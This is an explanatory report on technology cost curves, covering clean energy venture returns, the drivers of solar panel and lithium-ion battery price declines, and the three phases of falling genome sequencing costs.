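Biotechnology needs plenty of capital too. Biotech start-ups that reached an exit had raised $80 million on average after their first round, not far below the $94 million for energy start-ups without a digital product. Digital energy companies, such as those making smart sensors, needed only about $50 million, the same as computing start-ups. If capital were the main problem, digital energy companies should have kept doing well, but their early success didn't last. Among companies that started between 2003 and 2009, venture-backed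 digital energy firms were 44 percentage points more likely to reach an exit than similar firms without venture money. For those that started between 2010 and 2016, the gap was 12 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while in computing it was still 36.

Van den Heuvel and Popp also argue that if money were scarce in clean energy, investors would fund only the best companies, which would then outperform the unfunded ones by an unusually wide margin. They found the opposite. This is decent evidence against a shortage of first-round money but weaker evidence about money for factories, because start-ups that raised a first round and then couldn't get funding for a plant would also have a low exit rate.

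The researchers favor weak demand as the explanation, and they tested it using an unexpected election result. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat, which ended hopes for a national limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits. In the following nine months, clean energy's share of first rounds fell from 4.9% to 3.7%. Clean energy start-ups that raised money in the six months before the vote were also less likely to raise more later, relative to computing start-ups, than those that raised it afterwards. The researchers interpret this to mean that investors had been funding weaker companies while they expected help from Congress.

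The test covers only 34 clean energy companies, and the effect on later fundraising is no longer statistically significant when the comparison covers nine months on each side of the vote instead of six. Weak demand is also a poor explanation for solar. World solar capacity grew rapidly throughout the boom and the bust, so customers were buying panels, but from other companies. Weak demand better explains the losses on products such as biofuels, which needed a carbon price to compete.

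The researchers' other explanation, a lack of very large wins, is stronger. Only 1.6% of clean energy companies that raised a first round returned at least ten times the money invested, against 2.1% in computing and 2.6% in biotechnology. The best clean energy investment, the energy software company Opower, returned 56 times the money, while Facebook returned 832 times and the games company Roblox 4,651 times. A dominant computing company can keep competitors out because users want to be where other users are, and a drug company can do so with patents. A company that sells electricity has neither advantage, however cheap its power becomes.

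### The climate investments of the 2020s

Venture capital returned to the sector around 2020 under the name of climate technology. Most funds from that wave have not reached the end of their ten-year terms, so their final returns are unknown, but the signs in mid-2025 were poor. CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025) reported that the funds' backers were five to seven years into the cycle and still waiting for exits, with few to be found.

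Exits picked up in 2026. ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026) reports that 152 climate companies were sold or went public in the first half of the year. Fervo Energy, which drills for geothermal power, raised about $2 billion in its share offering, and the nuclear company X-Energy raised $1 billion. Both companies' shares rose by more than a quarter on their debut, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). But most of the other exits were sales, and the number of exits does not show whether investors made a profit.

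New investment reached $26.1 billion in that half-year, 55% more than a year earlier. About a third of it went to companies building data centres that run on low-carbon power, up from 3%. Excluding those companies, investment grew only about 5%. The number of deals fell by a quarter, to a five-year low. *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes an industry insider who called the new investors "a bunch of tourists". Specialist climate venture funds are on track to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021. Rozmaryn considers this healthy, because general investors and corporate customers now buy the technologies on their merits. That is true of some technologies, such as geothermal power, but investment in low-carbon fuels fell 56% as American subsidies ended.

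Northvolt, a Swedish company that planned to make battery cells for European carmakers, was the largest failure. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the biggest in modern Swedish history according to Realtid's *Tidigare anställda köper Northvolt-teknik* (2026). Sightline Climate (2025) blames policy changes and the end of very low interest rates for that year's bankruptcies, which also included the American solar company Sunnova and the battery recycler Li-Cycle. Northvolt also had trouble in its own factory at Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, where production stayed far below plan. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024 after delays.

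Patient investors and committed customers would probably not have saved every cleantech start-up of 2006. The battery maker Northvolt had the backing those companies lacked. Volkswagen was its largest shareholder, carmakers had placed large orders in advance, and it had raised billions of dollars in equity and loans. It still could not produce good cells fast enough to compete with Asian manufacturers whose cells kept getting cheaper.

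The American battery company Lyten bought Northvolt's assets in 2026, and agreed to pay only about €60 million for its site in northern Germany, according to Tageblatt's *Lyten übernimmt Northvolt-Gelände wohl für 60 Millionen Euro* (2026). Lyten is also the preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries, a Norwegian manufacturer that went bankrupt in May 2026, according to Evertiq's *Lyten selected as preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries* (2026). At Skellefteå, Lyten imports its cathode material, a main ingredient of a battery cell, from Asia. Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026) reports that Lyten is looking for a partner to make the material on site.

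## Why did solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper?

Cheap silicon panels drove the thin-film start-ups out of business, and the panels kept getting cheaper after those companies had closed. Lithium-ion batteries also kept getting cheaper. Engineers and manufacturers cut the cost of both products through many separate changes to materials, efficiency and factory size, and the savings compounded. Chips, by contrast, improved because their components shrank.

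### Solar prices since 1956

Farmer and Lafond report that panel prices fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, which is about 13% a year, or a halving every five years. From 1980 the rate was closer to 10%. Some of the early fall came from a shift in customers from satellites to buyers on the ground. Solar cells were first used practically in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I, and satellites need better and more reliable cells than roofs do. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) starts its analysis in 1980 because that is when use on Earth overtook use in space.

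Solar panel prices kept falling after 2013, and by 2024 Chinese factories were exporting standard panels for roughly $0.10 a watt. That is about $0.07 in 2013 dollars, an eleventh of the 2013 price. Some of that drop may not last, because Chinese companies had built far more factories than the market needed and many were selling at a loss.

The fall in solar panel prices paused in 2026. Weak demand pushed prices down outside China in July, according to *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) by SMM, a metals-market information service. Rising material and production costs in China then led manufacturers to raise their asking prices in August. By the end of September, the export price of standard panels was above its August low but below its early July level. *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports an increase in Europe after two months of falls.

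American buyers pay much more. The US government has put tariffs on solar imports under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. The median price of imported panels has since risen more than 40%, according to *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026). By December, American prices had passed $0.40 a watt, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026). If panels normally get 10% cheaper each year, a 40% rise cancels a little more than three years of price declines.

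### What made panels cheaper

Solar's learning rate of about 20% does not show what changed inside the factory, so Kavlak and colleagues built a formula for the cost of a panel from its parts. In outline, for each wafer (the thin slice of silicon that becomes a solar cell),

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power output × yield)

Silicon cost depends on the wafer's area and thickness, the amount lost in sawing and the price per kilogram. The cost of other materials, such as glass and silver paste, grows in proportion to area. Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, and they fall per unit of output as the factory gets larger. Yield is the share of the output that works. The table gives some of the values used in the formula.

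| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Wafer thickness (micrometres) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of silicon that ends up in the wafer | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Price of purified silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output per year (megawatts) | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |
| Cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |

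Silicon is an example of how the savings multiplied. Thinner wafers and less waste cut the silicon used per unit of area 6.25-fold. Its price per kilogram fell 4.8-fold, each square centimetre produced 1.9 times as much power, and fewer panels were faulty. Together, these four changes, none larger than 6.25-fold, cut the cost of silicon about 73-fold, from roughly $12 per watt to 17 cents (prices and costs are in 2015 dollars).

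Higher efficiency caused almost 25% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012, more than any other variable. It lowers the cost per watt by spreading the cost of making a panel over more watts. Nearly doubling the efficiency would by itself have cut the cost per watt by 47%.

Factory size mattered mainly after 2001. In the formula, doubling the number of panels a plant makes cuts plant costs per panel by 17%. The number of panels per plant grew about fivefold between 1980 and 2001, enough to cut those costs by a third. It then grew about 41-fold by 2012, enough to cut the remaining costs by 63%.

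Kavlak and colleagues also traced these technical changes back to research, larger factories and practice on the production line. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period. After 2001 larger factories contributed almost as much, while practice on the line contributed less. Dividing the savings this way involves some judgement, because one saving can have several causes. Better yield, for example, might come from laboratory research or from workers noticing what breaks.

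Solar power followed Wright's law, but workers' practice contributed little to the fall in cost. Cumulative production was mostly a proxy for research and bigger factories, which sales pay for. Governments that subsidised solar power therefore probably lowered its cost by enlarging the market. MIT News, reporting on the study, says such policies played a critical role.

Martin Green, who has worked on silicon cells for decades, argues in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that this kind of accounting misses the chance combinations of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The arithmetic still holds, since thinner wafers saved money whoever thought of them. But it explains only what happened in one case, and a forecaster cannot assume that the next technology will have the same luck.

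### Panels and reactors

Solar panels are small, identical and made in factories, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them. It takes 2.5 million panels of 400 watts to match the capacity of a one-gigawatt reactor, so factories repeat the same steps 2.5 million times for each gigawatt. The world has built about 650 power reactors, a little over nine doublings from the first one, and several billion solar panels, about 32 doublings.

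Experiments on panels are also quick and cheap. An engineer can try a thinner wafer on one production line, measure the results within weeks and go back to the old thickness if too many break. A reactor takes five to fifteen years to build, so its designers may have to settle the next design before they know how the last one performed. A bad batch of panels costs little, but a mistake in a reactor can delay the entire plant. A company can also copy a panel factory by buying the machines that worked elsewhere, while each reactor has to suit its own site, local contractors and national regulator.

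Linked parts make this worse. Changing a reactor's cooling system, for example, can mean changing pipes, buildings and safety documents. In the United States, regulators also tightened the rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

The cost of American nuclear electricity rose two- to threefold, and Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Britain's Hinkley Point C plant has a guaranteed price of 9.25 pence (about 14 US cents) per kilowatt-hour in 2012 prices. It was due to open in 2023 and is still under construction.

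Small size cannot be the whole explanation. Bicycles and fridges are also small, identical and factory-made, yet Our World in Data lists them among the technologies that don't follow Wright's law. This is probably because people already own so many of them that cumulative production now doubles very slowly. Solar panels and reactors also differ in regulation, safety and subsidies, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from size. The US Department of Energy's *Evaluating the Causes of Photovoltaics Cost Reduction*, a profile of the MIT project on why solar is different, says the competing explanations have different implications for how to keep costs falling.

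### How the solar cost forecasts turned out

Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Electricity from American rooftops cost roughly 12 cents or more that year, around the top of that range or above it. The forecast was closer for large solar farms, which Nagy and colleagues noted typically cost two-thirds as much as home systems. That implies a forecast of 4 cents, about 30% below the 2020 world average of nearly 6 cents that the International Renewable Energy Agency reported for new large farms.

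The forecast was made when material costs had made solar unusually expensive, and its trend line implied a sharp price drop in the first year. Panel prices did soon collapse. The forecast for home systems was too low, mainly because they also need an installer, a permit and electrical work, which did not get cheaper as fast as panels.

Farmer and Lafond, who forecast only panel prices, put the odds at 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their central forecast was a fall of about 10% a year, which lowers the natural logarithm of the price by 1.7 over 17 years and takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 a watt. By their formula, the typical error in the logarithm over that period is about 1.03. An unchanged price would be about 1.65 typical errors above the central forecast, and the chance of an error at least that large in that direction is about 5%.

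That outcome now looks much less likely than 5%. Even in the United States, the price would have to double by 2030, or nearly triple after allowing for inflation since 2013. So far the forecast has been too high. Its central figure for 2024 was $0.27 in 2013 dollars, about four times what Chinese exporters were charging, while the typical error at eleven years is a factor of about 2.2. Many buyers paid more than the Chinese export price, so a world average would be closer to the forecast. One technology cannot show whether a 5% probability was right, but the method predicted prices better than assuming solar would stay expensive.

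### Lithium-ion batteries

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes. Manufacturers combine many cells with a casing, wiring and electronics to make a pack. Buyers compare both by the price per kilowatt-hour of storage.

Researchers used to disagree widely about how fast lithium-ion battery prices were falling. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found published learning rates from 14% to 30%. Depending on which study's price data were extrapolated, cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027. Ziegler and Trancik traced 25 price series back to their original sources, separated cells by shape and combined the most reliable series into one. They found that the price of cells had fallen about 97% since they went on sale in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016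 it fell 13% a year, and the learning rate was 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones.

The learning rate depends on how analysts count production. For all cells it is 20.4% by number of cells but 18.9% by total kilowatt-hours. The energy in an average cell has risen, so kilowatt-hours doubled more times than the number of cells over the same fall in price, and the fall per doubling was smaller. The learning rate also depends on the years chosen. Ziegler and Trancik calculated it for every interval of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016, and the results varied widely for short intervals but less for long ones. The average rate showed no clear trend as they used more recent data.

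Price per kilowatt-hour also doesn't reflect how small and light a battery is, which matters in phones and cars. Cells now hold far more energy in the same volume. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as well as price, their estimate of the yearly improvement rose from 13% to 17%, and their estimate of the learning rate rose from 20% to 27%. They suggested that batteries for the power grid, where size and weight matter less, might get cheaper faster than batteries for phones and cars.

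That suggestion has held up fairly well. *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), a summary of the energy research company BloombergNEF's annual survey, reports that packs for stationary storage became 45% cheaper in 2025. At $70 per kilowatt-hour, they were the cheapest kind for the first time. But overcapacity in China caused part of the drop, and part of the drop soon reversed.

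The causes are less clear for batteries than for solar panels. Ziegler and Trancik found that battery prices tracked time, cumulative production and patents about equally well. Prices fell 40% for each doubling of cumulative patent filings. Time, production and patents all increased together, and the researchers say that separating the causes requires an engineering-based cost model like the one for solar panels.

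### When battery prices rose

Battery pack prices fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of clean transport. That is an average decline of about 16% a year. Prices have risen only twice in BloombergNEF's survey.

Battery pack prices rose in 2022 because raw materials were expensive. Carmakers were the main customers, and many used cells with nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC) in one electrode, the cathode. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells use iron and phosphate instead. Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time* reports that LFP cells became 27% more expensive that year but still cost about 20% less than NMC cells. The spread of LFP kept the average price from rising further.

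The second increase was in 2026. The average pack reached $117, up 5% after inflation, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), which gives these figures from the latest BloombergNEF survey:

| Battery packs | Price per kilowatt-hour, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All packs, world average | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
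| China, all uses | $88 | +2% |
| Europe, all uses | $130 | −4% |
| North America, all uses | $145 | +16% |

Storage projects in China bought more batteries than the industry had expected, which left LFP cells in short supply while materials were getting more expensive. China also cut its tax rebate on battery exports and introduced a new tax on batteries. In North America, tariffs and the cost of making batteries locally raised prices. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that, according to Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, prices peaked early in the year and have been falling since. Stoikou expects such swings to have little effect on the trend over five or ten years.

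Even after the rise, stationary packs cost about 30% less than in 2024. But forecasters who knew the market well still wrongly predicted whether prices would rise or fall in a single year. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected pack prices to fall 3% in 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). In 2022 BloombergNEF had expected them to reach $100 by 2026.

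### The cost floor

Raw materials can raise the price of a battery however much its makers have learned. Some forecasters therefore split the cost into a part that learning reduces and a floor, F, that it does not:

cost = F + (C₀ − F) · (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was X₀, and b sets the learning rate as before. As production grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the cost approaches F.

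Suppose a battery costs $100, of which $50 is materials, and the learning rate on the rest is 20%.

| Doublings of cumulative production | Cost with a $50 floor | Cost with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $90 | $80 |
| 3 | $76 | $51 |
| 6 | $63 | $26 |
| 10 | $55 | $11 |

The total cost falls 10% in the first doubling, 8% in the third and only 2% in the tenth, although manufacturers learn just as fast throughout. The floor may not show up at all in early data. If materials were only $5 of the original $100, the first doubling would still cut the total by 19%, compared with 20% if there were no floor.

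A floor also makes the price more sensitive to the cost of materials as the product gets cheaper. At the start of the example, materials are half the cost of the battery, so a 30% rise in their price adds 15% to the total. After three doublings they are two-thirds of the cost, and the same rise adds 20%. This may partly explain why both price increases in the BloombergNEF survey came in its later years. Other factors must also matter, because battery metals became more expensive in 2025 and pack prices still fell 8%. Prices fell because manufacturers had long-term contracts, competed fiercely and were switching to LFP.

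The floor, F, is hard to determine. It is the cost of the least material that a working design needs, at the lowest price that suppliers can sustain, and it can be far below the current cost of materials. In 1980, materials made up 69% of the cost of a solar panel, or about $20 a watt. A forecast that used that $20 as the floor would have been badly wrong, because by 2012 materials cost about $0.70 a watt. They still made up 65% of the total, so their cost had fallen about as fast as the other costs.

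Battery makers have lowered the floor on cost by switching to cheaper materials. In 2025 LFP packs cost $81 per kilowatt-hour, 37% less than NMC packs at $128. LFP cells hold less energy per kilogram, but that is acceptable for many cars and nearly all grid batteries. If the battery in the example switches, after three doublings, from a chemistry with $50 of materials to one with $30, its cost drops at once from $76 to $56 and can then fall toward $30 instead of $50. When buyers switch gradually, the average price falls smoothly, and on a graph this looks the same as ordinary learning.

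The new chemistry still has a cost floor, because LFP cells need roughly 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 陆 (2026) reports that lithium carbonate has fallen from a high of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. That cuts the cost of the lithium from about $18 to $7 per kilowatt-hour, a large change when cells cost $58. Tian Qingjun of the Chinese energy company Envision estimates that this price change alone could make storage systems at least 15% cheaper, though manufacturers would keep part of the saving.

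Sodium-ion cells replace the lithium with sodium, which is abundant and cheap. BloombergNEF first included them in its survey in 2026, at $80 compared with $58 for LFP cells. They cost more because few factories make them. With a 20% learning rate, they would reach $58 after about 1.4 doublings of cumulative production. But LFP is getting cheaper too, and cheap lithium removes much of the reason to switch.

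McKerracher reports that the lowest prices in the 2025 survey were $36 for a cell and $50 for a pack. Unless those makers were selling at a loss, the floor for the cheapest cells is below $36, well under the current average. The formula is useful for a single design over a few doublings. Over longer periods, a forecaster also has to judge whether another chemistry could replace the current one.

### Mark Mills's objection

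Mark Mills, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argued in *The "New Energy Economy"* (2019) that energy hardware cannot improve the way computing has. Solar cells and wind turbines were already more than halfway to their physical limits, so he thought tenfold gains were over. Batteries hold far less energy than fuel of the same weight. He estimated that storing a barrel of oil's worth of energy would take more than 20,000 pounds of Tesla batteries, costing $200,000.

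Mills is right about efficiency, since silicon solar cells can become at most about 1.2 times as efficient as they are now. He is also right about energy density. A lithium-ion cell can store at most about 590 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol holds about 12,000. Engines waste most of the energy in their fuel, but the remaining gap is still too large for battery-powered airliners to fly long routes.

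Mills's argument is weakest where it moves from efficiency to cost. Between 1980 and 2012, the efficiency of solar panels rose 1.9-fold while their cost per watt fell 27-fold, so other savings together cut the cost about 14-fold. The pattern has continued since Mills wrote, with Chinese export prices more than halving between 2019 and 2024 while the efficiency of standard panels rose by roughly a tenth.

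Mills may still be right that panels will not get ten times cheaper again, though the reason would be the cost of materials. At $0.10 a watt and 220 watts per square metre, a panel sells for $22 per square metre. A tenth of that, $2.20, would barely pay for the glass. Higher efficiency would spread the cost of the glass over more watts, but two-layer cells, which have an efficiency limit of 45%, could only about double today's output.

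His battery figure has also held up. A barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of heat, and at the 2026 average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, batteries to store that much energy would cost $199,000. But the comparison leaves out how often the battery is used. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* gives a 2025 world average of $117 per kilowatt-hour for a complete storage system. If the system lasts 15 years and charges and discharges 350 times a year, the equipment adds about 2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers, before interest, losses and maintenance. At 200 times a year it adds about 4 cents, and if it charges in summer and discharges in winter, once a year, it adds $7.80.

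Cheap batteries can therefore move solar power from noon to evening, but they cannot economically store it for the winter. Many storage plants don't even complete one cycle a day. BloombergNEF's Zou Xiangning told Yicai that plants in China's better regions run about 350 cycles a year, while those in most regions run only 150 to 250.

### What stayed expensive

Panels and cells are only part of what a customer buys. Farmer and Lafond pointed out in 2015 that the other costs of a solar installation had not fallen as fast as panel costs in recent years. The gap is widest for homes. An American home system costs around $3 a watt, so panels at $0.40 make up about an eighth of the price. The rest pays for electronics, cables, labor, permits, inspections and finding customers. Roofs and local paperwork vary, so installers cannot repeat one job millions of times as a factory does.

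Large solar farms have done better. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the farms' installation costs have fallen about as fast as their equipment costs since 1990. Builders put up thousands of identical rows on open ground, and more efficient panels need fewer frames, cables and workers for the same output.

Complete battery systems also cost much more than the batteries in them. Joule Post puts Tesla's Megapack 3, a container-sized battery for the grid, at about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation, compared with $89 for an average storage rack. The difference covers the inverter (which converts the battery's direct current for the grid), cooling, controls and software. At those prices, halving the price of the racks would make the system only 16% cheaper.

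Much of this extra cost depends on where the buyer is. In 2023 a storage system in China cost about half as much as one in the United States, and by 2025 about a third, according to Zou. Physics is the same in both countries, so the difference must come from things such as tariffs, wages, rules and competition. Larger cells could lower some of these costs because they need fewer containers, less land and less cable, but a Chinese engineer quoted in the same article said that fire rules requiring wide gaps between containers can cancel part of the saving on land.

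Of all the costs of building a plant, grid connection is the least like the cost of solar panels. Each connection needs its own study and often a new line or a large transformer. It also needs the agreement of a grid operator, which may have a long queue of other projects. Making more panels doesn't shorten that queue, and may lengthen it, because cheaper panels lead more developers to apply.

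## What does the cost curve of genome sequencing show?

The cost of DNA sequencing fell about 180,000-fold in twenty years, but at three very different speeds, and the fastest decline lasted only four years. Forecasters often cite sequencing as proof that biology can improve as fast as computing, because it got cheaper faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's records, including transistors.

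### What NHGRI measured

Sequencing means reading the order of the four chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. Since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the large laboratories it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) explains how the institute turned these reports into its well-known chart. Wetterstrand compiles the chart's data.

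The laboratories reported what they spent and how many bases they read. NHGRI worked out the cost per megabase (a million bases) and then calculated

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 megabases × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. Machines make errors and read fragments from random places, so one pass is not enough. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 until 2007, 10 for a single report in January 2008, and 30 after that, because the newer machines read shorter fragments. In October 2005 a megabase cost $767, which gives $13.8 million per genome at a coverage of 6.

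That figure is an estimate, and in 2005 the laboratories were working on other species. A real project could cost more. The dog genome, which is similar in size to ours and was published that year, cost about $30 million in total.

NHGRI counts the cost of labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and sequencing machines, spreading the price of the machines over three years. It leaves out quality control, developing new methods, managing individual projects and almost all later analysis, including finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's and working out what the differences mean. The chart therefore shows a large laboratory's cost of producing raw data.

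The product being priced also changed. Since 2008, the figures have been based on the assumption that laboratories compare DNA fragments with an existing human genome instead of assembling a new one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". The cheap genomes depend on the first one, which NHGRI estimates cost between $500 million and $1 billion to sequence. The often-quoted $2.7 billion is the cost of the whole American part of the Human Genome Project, including work on other species and on new technology.

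### How the chart became famous

Rob Carlson, an American analyst of the biotechnology industry, started collecting sequencing costs in 2000, mostly by phoning laboratories. Carlson (2022) recalls that one reviewer of his 2003 paper was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Kurzweil began citing Carlson's figures, and a 2006 Economist article popularized the name "Carlson curves". Carlson later stopped tracking sequencing costs and now refers people to NHGRI's data.

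NHGRI wanted the figures so that its staff would know which projects they could afford. Its chart also has a line for Moore's law, on which the cost halves every two years, and in 2008 the cost of sequencing drops abruptly away from that line. Speakers at genetics conferences, a National Academies report and The Economist have reproduced the chart. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe its fame as unintended.

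### Two ways of reading DNA

Until 2007 the laboratories used a method that the biochemist Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. A technician copies a fragment of DNA many times, adding some altered bases that stop the copying wherever they land. This produces copies of every possible length, each with a coloured dye that identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a capillary, a very thin glass tube. Shorter copies travel faster, so a detector at the far end records the colours in the order of the bases. Each capillary read one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time, and a typical machine had 96 capillaries.

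The machines that the laboratories adopted in 2008 read millions of DNA fragments at once. In Illumina's design, which came to dominate, the fragments stick to a glass surface and the machine copies each one into a tiny cluster. It then adds one coloured base to every fragment, photographs the surface and repeats the process. The same chemicals wash over all the clusters and one photograph records them all, so packing the clusters closer together produces more data at little extra cost.

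Sequencing benefited from geometric scaling, as chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking the DNA clusters because each one only has to be bright enough for the camera to tell four colours apart.

NHGRI raised the coverage to 30 because each fragment yielded only 75 to 150 bases. Between October 2007 and January 2012, the cost per megabase fell about 4,700-fold and the cost per genome fell about 930-fold, so a forecaster has to specify which cost they are predicting.

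### Three rates of decline

The cost per genome falls into three periods:

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months | 35% |
| January 2008 to January 2012 | $3.06 million | $7,666 | 5.6 months | 78% |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $525 | 32 months | 23% |

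The chapter's table of cost per genome has three stray rows around 2016, so its later figures are dated nine months too late. The later dates here come from the table of cost per megabase, which does not have this error. The final figure of $525 matches the one that DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* takes from NHGRI's dataset.

The costs are not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025) notes. Adjusting them would shorten the last halving time to about 29 months. The last two figures are also based on very little sequencing, because by then the laboratories were reporting only enough data for about 23 genomes a quarter.

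Since 2012, the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen more slowly than Moore's law. In January 2012, a genome cost about 350 times less than it would have if the cost had halved every two years since 2001. By May 2022, it cost only about 140 times less than it would have at that rate.

The fall was uneven within each period too. The cost dropped 13-fold in 2008, 5-fold in 2009, 2.2-fold in 2010 and 2.7-fold in 2011, so most of the slowdown came before 2012. After 2012 the cost mostly fell in steps. It fell from $4,211 to $1,363 between April and July 2015, when the laboratories brought in Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that ran many genomes in parallel. It then hardly changed for more than three years before falling from $1,392 to $606 between November 2018 and May 2019, probably because the laboratories had moved to Illumina's newer NovaSeq machines. These two drops cut the cost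 sevenfold in a total of nine months, while it only halved over the other nine and a half years of the period.

### Extending the early trends to 2019

Sequencing a genome cost $695 in the quarter to November 2019. This is a solid figure to test forecasts against, because the laboratories produced more data in that quarter than in any other, enough for about 18,000 genomes.

| Trend a forecaster extends | Forecast for November 2019 | Error |
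|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | about $41,700 | 60 times too high |
| 2008 to 2012 | about 6 cents | 11,000 times too low |
| 2001 to 2012, as a single trend | about $6 | 115 times too low |

The six-cent forecast was too low, because even the plastic tube that holds the sample costs more than that. The forecast from the capillary years was too high, because nobody could have predicted from that data that a much cheaper method was about to replace capillaries.

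Using a longer record does not solve the problem, because the single trend from 2001 to 2012 averages two methods, and its halving time of about nine months matches neither. The rate of improvement depended on the method and its stage of development. The same is true of the 57% a year rate that Farmer and Lafond measured for sequencing.

Their formula for forecast errors would have shown forecasters that they should not plan around a genome that cost a few dollars. Between January 2004 and January 2012 the cost fell 64% in an average year, but the yearly falls varied so much that K, the standard deviation of the noise, is about 0.77, five times the value for solar panels. Applied to those eight yearly changes, the method forecasts about $2.40 for November 2019, with a typical error of a factor of 35 in either direction, or a range from 7 cents to $86. The actual cost was still well above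 that range, about 1.6 typical errors from the forecast.

### Wright's law fits, for a poor reason

The cost decline looks much steadier when measured against production instead of time. The laboratories' cumulative output doubled about five times in the capillary years, ten times between 2008 and 2012, and five times after that, which gives learning rates of about 40%, 46% and 41%. The first rate is rough because the count leaves out work before 2001. A forecaster in January 2012 who used the 46% rate and knew in advance how much the laboratories would sequence would have forecast about $430 for November 2019, far closer to the actual $695 than any of the forecasts based on time.

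But the fit is weak evidence that experience lowered the cost. NHGRI gave the laboratories a budget, and they sequenced about as much as it would buy, so output rose whenever sequencing got cheaper, for whatever reason. In the quarter to November 2019, 18,000 genomes at $695 each came to about $12.6 million, which is most of a quarter's share of the $60 million yearly budget. The cost can nearly be worked out from the budget and the output, so a forecast that uses the actual output already includes most of the answer.

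### Why the fall slowed

Reading many fragments at once lowers only the costs that the fragments share. Each person's DNA still needs its own preparation, which now sets a floor on the cost of a genome. Technicians break the DNA into pieces, repair the ends, attach short stretches of known DNA, copy the pieces and check the result, which takes hours, according to Illumina's *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025). If preparation costs $50 per person, it would be less than 1% of the cost of a $7,666 genome but half the cost of a $100 genome. Halving every other cost would then make the $100 genome only 25% cheaper.

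In 2024 Illumina changed its strategy from lowering the price per billion bases to lowering the cost of the whole process, from preparing samples to analysing data. It says this is because customers often complain that the process is complicated and takes too long. Illumina charges more for sequencing itself than its newer rivals do, so it also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the other steps.

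Some of the costs of reading probably rise with every fragment as well. Ultima Genomics, a Californian rival, sequences on a round silicon wafer. In February 2025 it announced over 50% more output per wafer and a price cut of 20% (Ultima Genomics, 2025). If the wafer were the only cost, 50% more output would have allowed a cut of 33%. In October 2026 it doubled the output per wafer, which would have allowed a cut of 50% on the same assumption, but the price of a genome fell 25%. Either some costs grow with the amount of data or Ultima kept part of the saving.

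Carlson instead attributed the slowdown to a lack of competition. Early in 2013, on his blog Synthesis, he had played down the slowdown and credited the earlier fall to competition between technologies. A year later he wrote there that prices had stopped falling steeply. He argued that Illumina's machines now produced so much of the world's data that the company was in effect setting the price for the industry, and that it had no reason to cut that price until a serious competitor threatened its market share.

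The timing supports Carlson. NHGRI had stopped collecting figures on the two rival second-generation machines at the start of 2013 because Illumina's machines dominated production. Illumina also limited the low price of the HiSeq X Ten to human genomes. Carlson cites a report that the limit was in the software, which suggests that the company could choose who got cheap sequencing.

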